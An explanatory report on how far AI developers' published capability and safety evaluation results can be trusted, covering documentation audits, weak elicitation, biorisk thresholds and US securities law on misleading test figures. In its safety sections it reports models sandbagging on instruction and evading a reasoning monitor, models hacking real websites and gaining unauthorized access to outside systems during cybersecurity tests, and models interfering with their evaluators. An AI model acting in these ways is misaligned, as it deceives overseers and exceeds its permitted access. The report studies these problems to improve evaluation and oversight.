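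The audit also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This low figure is mainly due to missing "benchmark cards", which a separate project generates automatically and which supply most of the fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the rest.

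Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete, but argue that any platform using the same sources would show the same gaps. That is probably true, but it doesn't show who left the information out. Someone could find out by randomly sampling incomplete entries and looking for the missing settings in the developers' original documents.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, relied on the companies' own disclosures, which makes their findings better evidence about developers. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with two researchers scoring each answer separately. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers prepared reports on the other six from public documents, and all 13 had a chance to respond to their scores. Three of the questions are about the quality of capability results:

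| What the company disclosed | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Capability results, published when it released the model | 12 of 13 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 2 of 13 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 of 13 |

Only four of the companies published results of risk tests when they released their models.

In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, researchers applied these questions to Claude 4. Anthropic earned the first point by publishing many benchmark scores. The researchers did not award the second because Anthropic had not released the exact code and prompts, though it argued that outsiders could find its benchmarks online. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had added instructions to the prompt for Tau-bench, a customer service test, but an outsider would have needed the full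 setup to repeat the test. Anthropic gave no information about overlap with the training data.

The first point was easy to earn because incomplete results were enough. The other two were much harder because a company had to provide the information for every capability test it reported. A company that measured overlap for nine out of ten benchmarks would have received no credit, so the zero in the table doesn't prove that no company ever checks for overlap. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could also earn the first point with inaccurate scores.

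The results date from 2025, and most of these companies have since released newer models. The results also can't show a trend, because Wan and colleagues added the question about overlap that year and tightened the requirement for code and prompts.

Overlap is the most serious of these gaps because independent testing can't fill it. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark with reasonable settings, but only the developer can search its private training data for the questions. Outsiders can write new questions instead, but these may also be harder, as with the second version of ExploitBench.

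### Accurate scores, incomplete evidence

The audits measure different things, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Epoch AI checked whether published scores were right, while Baack and colleagues examined which scores developers chose to feature. A table could show only the tests a model won, and Epoch AI could still confirm every score by re-running those tests.

Selective reporting can also have a much larger effect than the inaccuracies Epoch AI found. Developers' own GPQA Diamond scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, but GPT-5's result against o3 ranged from a huge lead to a narrow loss, depending on which part of τ2-bench a reader saw. For a well-known benchmark, a reader will usually learn more by asking what the developer left out than by checking whether the score is right.

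The evidence that published results are accurate is strongest for multiple-choice tests, which are easy to repeat. It is much weaker for tests of long tasks that agents carry out with tools, where settings affect the results more and fewer outsiders have checked them. Companies that want a model to work unsupervised rely on these long-task tests.

None of these audits can show how many unfavorable results developers withhold. To measure that, an auditor would have to compare what a developer published with its full record of test runs, including runs on versions it never released.

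## Do safety test results support the conclusions drawn from them?

Developers also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or speed up AI research dangerously. Developers usually benefit from high scores, but on these tests a low score helps them, because it supports releasing the model without costly safeguards. They therefore benefit when testing fails to bring out the model's full abilities (weak elicitation).

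Developers also have some incentive to highlight dangerous skills, because these can be selling points. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a perfect ExploitBench score at the top.

### How weak testing lowers a score

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task would score about 10% with one attempt, but about 65% if one success in ten independent attempts were enough. Anthropic once planned to use the ten-attempt rule, reasoning that a developer could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

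Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argues that developers often underestimate their models. When Google DeepMind recalculated its only AI research score to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. On one set of hacking tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% through better elicitation. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, even though its evidence did not support that conclusion.

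He also compares two testers' results on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but the evaluation group METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

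Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these cases because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. The cases show how large the effect can be, but not how common it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It considered the risk of seriously underestimating capabilities low.

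### From a score to a conclusion about risk

Suppose a developer tests its model on laboratory troubleshooting and sets a threshold at the score of a good human expert. The model scores lower, and the developer concludes that the model could not help a novice make a weapon. The score supports this conclusion only if the test drew out most of the model's ability and a novice would need expert-level help with troubleshooting. A high score would not prove that the model could help, because the novice might still lack materials or manual skill.

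How much a low score should reassure people depends on how often a dangerous model would also score low. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous before the test, then:

chance of danger after a low score = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × H)

D is the chance that a dangerous model scores low, and H is the chance that a harmless one does. With invented numbers and a 20% chance of danger beforehand:

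| Quality of elicitation | Dangerous models that score low | Harmless models that score low | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 90% | 1.4% |
| Weak | 60% | 95% | 13.6% |

The developer could publish the same low score in both cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how the developer elicited the model's abilities. The reader also needs to know what threshold the developer set and why, the margin of error, and a comparison such as the score of human experts. The developer should also say what result would have changed its conclusion. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether any score would have led it to call the model dangerous.

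### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked for this kind of information in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. STREAM came out after the three reports, so the developers could not have followed it.

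For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to comment. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so the researchers counted 23.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 that applied |
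| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the standard, and for eight, at least one fully met it. These totals take the best result for each criterion from any report, like the composite rows that combine different versions of a model. Any single report gave readers much less. But most of the information missing from individual reports is practical to publish, since some competitor had already published it.

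No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and specifying what evidence would have overturned the report's conclusions. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic described a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested simple facts or planning that would be much more useful to an attacker.

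The researchers chose companies that were among the most open, so these results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is. They also date from spring 2025, cover one kind of risk and depend on the researchers' judgment.

### The virology test

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the nonprofit SecureBio asks models to solve problems with laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer, and it later tested OpenAI's models that way:

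| Format | o1 | o3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Select all correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this dangerous skill. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached the point where better models no longer score higher.

The harder format also magnifies small gains. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model judges each one independently. A model that is right about 81% of statements will get all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵). If its accuracy on single statements rises 4 points to 85%, it will get all five right 44% of the time, a gain of 9 points.

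Chance may have contributed too. The current version of the test has 322 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7.6 points for the difference between two independent scores of 59%, so a tie does not rule out a real improvement. Confidence intervals would have shown readers this uncertainty, but OpenAI's report gave none for this test.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, and OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had switched to SecureBio's preferred format.

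### Missing human scores

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Its chart showed that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors on six tests, which is little evidence of how dangerous it is. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

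DeepMind discloses that the experts took the virology test in the harder format and Gemini in the easier one, so its chart makes Gemini look better relative to the experts than it should. But DeepMind was also the only one of the three companies to publish labeled confidence intervals for that test.

### What can developers reasonably keep secret?

Some omissions protect the public. A test question about making a weapon could teach an attacker something, and so could a detailed account of how testers got the model to answer it. Publishing a whole test can also contaminate the training data of later models.

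Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with the most sensitive details removed, such as the name of the pathogen. For elicitation, they suggest developers show the full details to an independent expert, who can say publicly whether the testing was sound. STREAM gives credit for details withheld for security reasons if a third party vouches for them.

Anthropic (2025) took a similar approach in its pilot risk report. It removed some text that could have aided misuse or revealed commercial secrets, but gave METR the full version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Readers could not check the cuts themselves, but they could rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

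Security is a poor reason to omit the number of questions, the margin of error or the experts' average score, since none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers report worrying scores and then call their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI said o3 was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. By his account, o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation, meaning models were nearing the maximum score. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not crossed its threshold, but did not say how it reached that conclusion.

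He found similar gaps at the other two companies. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but didn't give Opus 4's score. Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into two of the three, so the unreported result must have been high. He concedes that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind did not say what score would have led it to a different conclusion.

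Developers can also resume relying on saturated tests without explaining why. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology tests could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said that its models were below the threshold on those tests but did not mention its earlier warning.

The post has no replies from any of the three companies. One commenter defended high thresholds by arguing that tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can match experts on a test and still be much less useful in practice. This reasonable argument may explain why the companies were not alarmed. It does not resolve Stein-Perlman's objection, because Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to make such arguments in their reports.

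### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card

By September 2026, OpenAI was explaining itself much more fully. In the Astra system card, OpenAI states a threshold for each of its four tests of whether a model could help novices make known biological weapons, and bases all four on the scores of human experts:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
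| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because an attacker might get around the safety training that makes Astra refuse some questions. On the tacit knowledge test, which covers know-how that experts rarely write down, the published percentages imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. Counting refusals as failures would have put Astra below the threshold, but counting them as successes or leaving them out (38 of 44, or 86%) puts it above.

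OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as "High" risk, which requires stronger safeguards. It added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change this conclusion. The fourth score, 45.4%, is below the 54% threshold, but the difference is within the margin of error, which is about 9.4 points for a test of 108 questions.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra has not reached the next level, "Critical", is weaker. For biology, that level covers helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for it. It came closest on predicting which variants of a virus shell would package successfully, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says three were difficult to set. It does not say how many Astra would have to cross to count as Critical.

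OpenAI also warns that its tests give "a lower bound on potential capabilities". A result above a threshold is therefore strong evidence that the model has crossed it, but a model that scores below a threshold might still cross it with better elicitation. This means the tests support the High rating better than they support the decision not to rate Astra Critical in biology. OpenAI did reduce one source of error by also testing a version of the model trained not to refuse.

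A low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In one test, which OpenAI is retiring, each task had five proteins, only one of which would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Choosing one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, although OpenAI had not told the models that only one would bind. Astra's score is unlikely to be a good measure of its knowledge of biology.

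A model could also score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

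OpenAI did not use these doubts to minimize every risk. It rated Astra Critical for hacking, which required it to strengthen its safeguards. Before the launch, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out that level of ability.

### Anthropic's comparisons and risk reports

Anthropic often assesses a smaller model by comparing it with a stronger one. In its public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says the model is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. Because Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy, Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5.5 does not either.

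Stein-Perlman had criticized a similar comparison in 2025, when Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic had not ruled out dangerous abilities in Opus 4, so the comparison did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The newer argument is sounder because Anthropic judged the stronger model to be below the threshold. But any mistake in judging Opus 5.5 will carry over to the judgment of Sonnet 5.5, and a model weaker on most tests may be stronger on the one that matters. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, beat two larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic discloses this and says Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

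Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

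METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people and offer more detailed answer options. As with Meta's hacking tests, the conclusion may well have been right, but readers could not have verified it from the developer's report.

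The problem had grown by August. Anthropic said it had not reached its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI assistance, SiliconANGLE reported. But it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026). Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that those tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic was candid about this weakness in its evidence, but its conclusion now depends more on judgment.

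Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the threshold's wording as much as on the tests. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling its researchers' productivity, and said the clarification did not significantly change its policy. But the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, even if exaggerated, could have crossed a threshold based on productivity.

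Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act in ways it did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It did so because of incidents during cybersecurity testing, not because a score crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions the company's assumption that it would notice serious misbehavior. He points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that this was discovered only in a later review.

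Outside review becomes more important as tests saturate, because nobody can check employees' judgment by rerunning a benchmark. METR's review exposed the weak evidence in the February report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an external review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so.

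## When do accurate figures mislead investors in law?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has detailed rules for adjusted profit figures but none for benchmark scores. Courts would therefore judge a score like any other statement to investors. A company can be liable for an accurate figure if it left out a fact investors needed to understand that figure, but usually not for saying nothing. The law is stricter for a prospectus, the document a company gives investors when it offers shares, than for a launch post.

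Launch posts can still fall under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, because it can apply to any public statement that influences people who trade a company's shares. The rule also covers private share sales. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors in November 2026, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

### What an investor has to prove

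Part (b) of the rule prohibits false statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading.

Suppose a developer announces that its model repairs 92% of bugs but doesn't mention that the model had four attempts at each bug and repairs only 70% on the first. An investor who bought shares after the announcement would have to prove that the 92% was misleading without this information, that the information was material, and that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance, since the price reflects public information. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss.

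A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Materiality therefore depends on the company's business as well as the size of the error. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. A false impression that Anthropic's models are ahead of its rivals' would matter more to its investors than a similar error would to investors in a company that earns most of its money from something else.

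The total mix also includes what other people publish. ARC Prize, for example, published GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with both harnesses. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that the information its own table left out was already available to investors.

A fact can be material to investors even if it isn't statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had not told investors about reports that users were losing their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test. An AI developer therefore can't assume that a bad evaluation result is immaterial just because it falls within the margin of error.

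Intent is often the hardest part to prove. Investors must describe facts that make intent or recklessness at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Sam Altman blamed the faulty bars in OpenAI's GPT-5 charts on tired staff working late. If a court believed that, it would probably find no fraud under Rule 10b-5, because ordinary carelessness is not enough.

### Half-truths and silence

The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining,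 and its share price fell 41%.

Moab, an investor, sued for fraud. It relied on Item 303, an SEC requirement that companies report known trends likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking this requirement is not enough for an investor to sue under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he tells his parents that he had dessert, that is a half-truth, and if he doesn't mention it, that is a pure omission.

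Moab argued that investors know about Item 303, so they take a company's silence to mean that it has no bad trends to report. This is almost the reverse of the unravelling argument, in which readers take silence as a sign of bad news. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Moab's argument because Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", so an investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

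A developer that publishes nothing about its model's reliability has therefore made a pure omission. If it says that the model completes 95% of long tasks but leaves out that this was the best of five runs, it has told a half-truth. Cases between these two are harder, such as a post that presents five benchmarks the model won and leaves out five it lost. The Court did not say how misleading a statement must be to count as a half-truth. Whether the post is one would probably depend on its wording. Investors who read "selected results" can tell that there are others, whereas "leads across coding, mathematics and office work" is misleading if most of the missing results contradict it.

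The ruling limits private lawsuits more than it limits the SEC, which can still enforce Item 303 directly.

### Stricter liability for share offerings

Companies have less freedom to stay silent when they sell shares to the public. They must first file a registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if this filing contains a false statement or a half-truth, or leaves out a material fact that the rules require it to include.

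Under Section 11, investors don't have to prove intent, and usually not reliance, so an honest mistake in a benchmark table could make the company liable. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. It can reduce the damages by proving that its shares fell for another reason, such as a general sell-off in AI stocks.

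Section 11 also requires investors to trace their shares to the registration statement, and courts judge that statement as it stood when it took effect. A score that was accurate and fairly presented on that day does not become misleading because a rival releases a better model a week later.

### Opinions, boasts and forecasts

Companies often present test results as opinions, such as "we believe our model is the safest available". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued the company, alleging kickbacks.

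The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors can't, however, expect every fact the company knows to support its opinion.

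This reasoning applies well to safety claims. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. If a company put such a conclusion in a prospectus without mentioning the survey, investors might reasonably assume it came from tests, and the omission could make the opinion misleading.

Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague praise, which they call puffery, because reasonable investors don't rely on it. "Industry-leading coding performance" would probably count as puffery, and so might OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model. A statement that names a test or gives a number is easier to check and therefore harder to dismiss as puffery.

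A 1995 law separately protects forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and gives specific warnings about what could go wrong. This protection would not cover a misleading benchmark table, because a past test result is not a forecast. The protection also doesn't apply to initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public.

### Two drug trials

Two cases about drug trials show how the law can treat selected or combined results. In August 2002 the American company InterMune announced results for Actimmune, a drug it was testing against a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its main goal of delaying death or worsening of the disease. In the headline of its press release, InterMune said that the data demonstrated a survival benefit, and in a subheading it said that the drug reduced deaths by 70% in patients with mild to moderate disease.

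| Patients | Deaths with Actimmune | Deaths with placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 330 patients | 16 of 162 (9.9%) | 28 of 168 (16.7%) | 0.084 |
| Mild to moderate disease | 6 of 126 (4.8%) | 21 of 128 (16.4%) | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. The 70% figure was accurate, and the press release disclosed that the trial had missed its main goal. But it did not disclose that InterMune had chosen the subgroup after seeing the results, so the p-value of 0.004 made the evidence look stronger than it was. If a company tested ten unrelated subgroups in a trial of a useless drug, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.004 or less would be about 4%, compared with 0.4% for a single subgroup chosen in advance.

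Subtracting the table's second row from the first shows that 10 of the 36 sicker patients on Actimmune died (28%), compared with 7 of the 40 on the placebo (18%). These numbers are too small to show that the drug was harmful, but they make the headline's general claim of a survival benefit look much weaker.

In *United States v. Harkonen*, a jury convicted InterMune's chief executive, Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud in 2009. Wire fraud is a general crime that requires intent to defraud, not a securities offense. The judge sentenced him to probation with six months of home confinement and fined him $20,000. Harkonen argued on appeal that the First Amendment protected the press release as a scientific interpretation. The federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

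The pardon did not reverse the courts' reasoning, although the appeals court's decision does not bind later courts. The medical question had a clearer outcome in 2007, when InterMune stopped a larger trial of 826 patients because Actimmune was not helping them live longer.

The SEC's 2018 case against Clovis Oncology concerned a figure that combined confirmed and unconfirmed responses to its lung cancer drug. Doctors count a patient as responding if the tumor shrinks by a set amount, and they confirm the response with a later scan. According to the SEC, Clovis told investors in 2015 that the drug worked in 60% of patients, which was the combined figure, when its executives knew that the rate was 42% on newer data that counted only confirmed responses. Clovis raised about $298 million from investors that July. In November it disclosed a rate of 28%, and its shares fell by about 70%.

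Clovis paid a $20 million penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on the 60% figure. Counting a task as solved after one success in several attempts could similarly mislead an investor trying to predict sales.

### Lawsuits over AI claims

Investors have filed many lawsuits about AI since 2023, most of them class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) gives counts from three trackers:

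| Year | Cornerstone Research | NERA | The D&O Diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 15 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 2026 | 15 by midyear | 18 by midyear | 24 through September |

If filings continued at the pace of the first half, Cornerstone's count would reach about 30 for 2026, nearly double the 2025 total. AI cases accounted for about 8% of new securities class actions in 2025 but 57% of the investor losses that Cornerstone measured, because several involved very large companies.

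These counts are a poor measure of how often companies misreport test results. They include lawsuits over data center spending, the cost of moving to AI, and AI announcements that companies allegedly used to inflate their share prices. Investors also sue when share prices rise and then fall, whether or not anyone misled them.

Courts have dismissed many of the cases. A New York judge dismissed the case against TELUS International in August 2026 because the investors had not identified a specific false claim about a product, and because the company did have AI capabilities. Judges also dismissed cases against GitLab, UiPath and iLearning that year. The judge in Innodata's case allowed the investors to refile.

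A benchmark table could give investors the specific claim that was missing in the TELUS case, but they would still have to show what the company left out and that it acted with intent. Legal 500 describes no ruling on whether a developer's benchmark score misled investors, so lawyers have to reason from cases like Harkonen and Clovis. The closest AI case it covers involves Evolv Technologies, whose investors said that it had overstated how well its AI scanners detected weapons and had recorded revenue improperly. The proposed $15 million settlement wouldn't decide whether either accusation was true.

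The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then announced three in August and September. All three alleged outright falsehoods, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). GenesisAI allegedly invented a list of waiting customers for its AI marketplace. TSAI Pro offered to rent out trading bots that, according to the SEC, did not exist. Cryptoaiml claimed its AI trading signals were 98% accurate, but the SEC says the company never made a trade.

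The SEC would have had a harder case against Cryptoaiml if the company had made real trades and reported only a period in which 98% of its signals were right. The SEC would then have had to show that omitting the other periods made the figure misleading, as it would with a selectively reported benchmark.

### Test results in two AI prospectuses

Two companies that develop leading AI models went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June. In its original filing, SpaceX told investors that xAI's Grok models had "achieved frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning" within two years of their first release, as measured by GPQA Diamond.

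The claimed score is probably accurate, since Epoch AI's re-test of Grok 4 closely matched xAI's figure. By naming the benchmark, the company also tells investors what it means by "scientific reasoning", although one multiple-choice test is a narrow measure of it. But the sentence describes a past result, and some investors would assume it was still true. If SpaceX knew that Grok had since fallen well behind and didn't say so anywhere in the prospectus, an investor could argue the sentence was a half-truth.

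SpaceX amended the filing at least twice before the sale, and its *S-1/A* is the second amendment. Liability under Section 11 would depend on whether the final version kept the sentence and what other information about Grok it included.

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and updated it on November 10. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Anthropic and its existing shareholders priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, with trading due to start the next day.

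Anthropic was unusually frank about the weaknesses of its tests. In a September draft, it said that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Wang and Soni report. In the October filing, it said AI models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. This could make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic also disclosed that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.

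Warnings like these protect a company only if they are themselves accurate. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning, because describing a past event as a mere possibility can be a half-truth. Anthropic's first risk factor avoids this problem by stating that the company's models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended ways, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The filing also describes how four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

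A company can't excuse a specific misleading number with a general warning. If it told investors that safety tests are unreliable, they still wouldn't know that a particular coding score was the best of four attempts.

Anthropic's prospectus says that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's technical staff had estimated a fourfold productivity gain. The periods and measures differ, so both figures could be accurate, but an investor who took the 45-fold increase as a productivity gain would be badly misled. Whether Anthropic could be liable would depend on how the prospectus explains the number, because courts read the document as a whole.

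Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. This would be a pure omission unless a rule required the figure or another statement in the prospectus implied one. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

### Applying the rules to one table

Suppose a developer is about to hold an IPO. It publishes this invented table in both its launch post and its prospectus, under the heading "Our new model beats its closest rival at software work":

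| Test | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs (500 tasks) | 84% | 78% |
| Long projects (200 tasks) | 63% | 60% |
| Code review (400 tasks) | 91% | 85% |

Every score is correct, but the company has left out five facts. The last two columns give the likely result if investors sued over each:

| What the company left out | Launch post, under Rule 10b-5(b) | Prospectus, under Section 11 |
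|---|---|---|
| The new model had four attempts at each bug and the rival had one; with one attempt, the new model scored 75% | Probably liable, if it knew | Probably liable |
| The code review score came from a version that is not for sale; the version on sale scored 79% | Probably liable, if it knew | Probably liable |
| The lead on long projects is within the margin of error | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
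| The rival won a fourth test, of finding security flaws, by 12 points | Uncertain | Uncertain, but easier to prove |
| Two customers that provide 30% of revenue are leaving because the model deletes files | Probably not liable | Probably liable |

The first two omissions are the most serious because they reverse the result. Investors would assume that both models had the same number of attempts and that customers could buy the version in the table. The omissions would matter less if the new model still led by several points on equal terms.

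On long projects, the margin of error for the difference is about 9.5 points, so the 3-point lead is weak evidence. But the table gives the number of tasks, so investors can calculate the margin themselves, and a 3-point lead on one test probably wouldn't affect the share price. The company would face more legal risk if it called the lead "statistically proven".

It is harder to decide whether leaving out the security test is misleading. Finding security flaws is part of software work, so the model's loss on that test weakens the heading's claim, but one loss in four tests doesn't clearly make it false. The heading would be false if it said the model won "every test we ran", while the company would have a much better defense if it said "Selected results".

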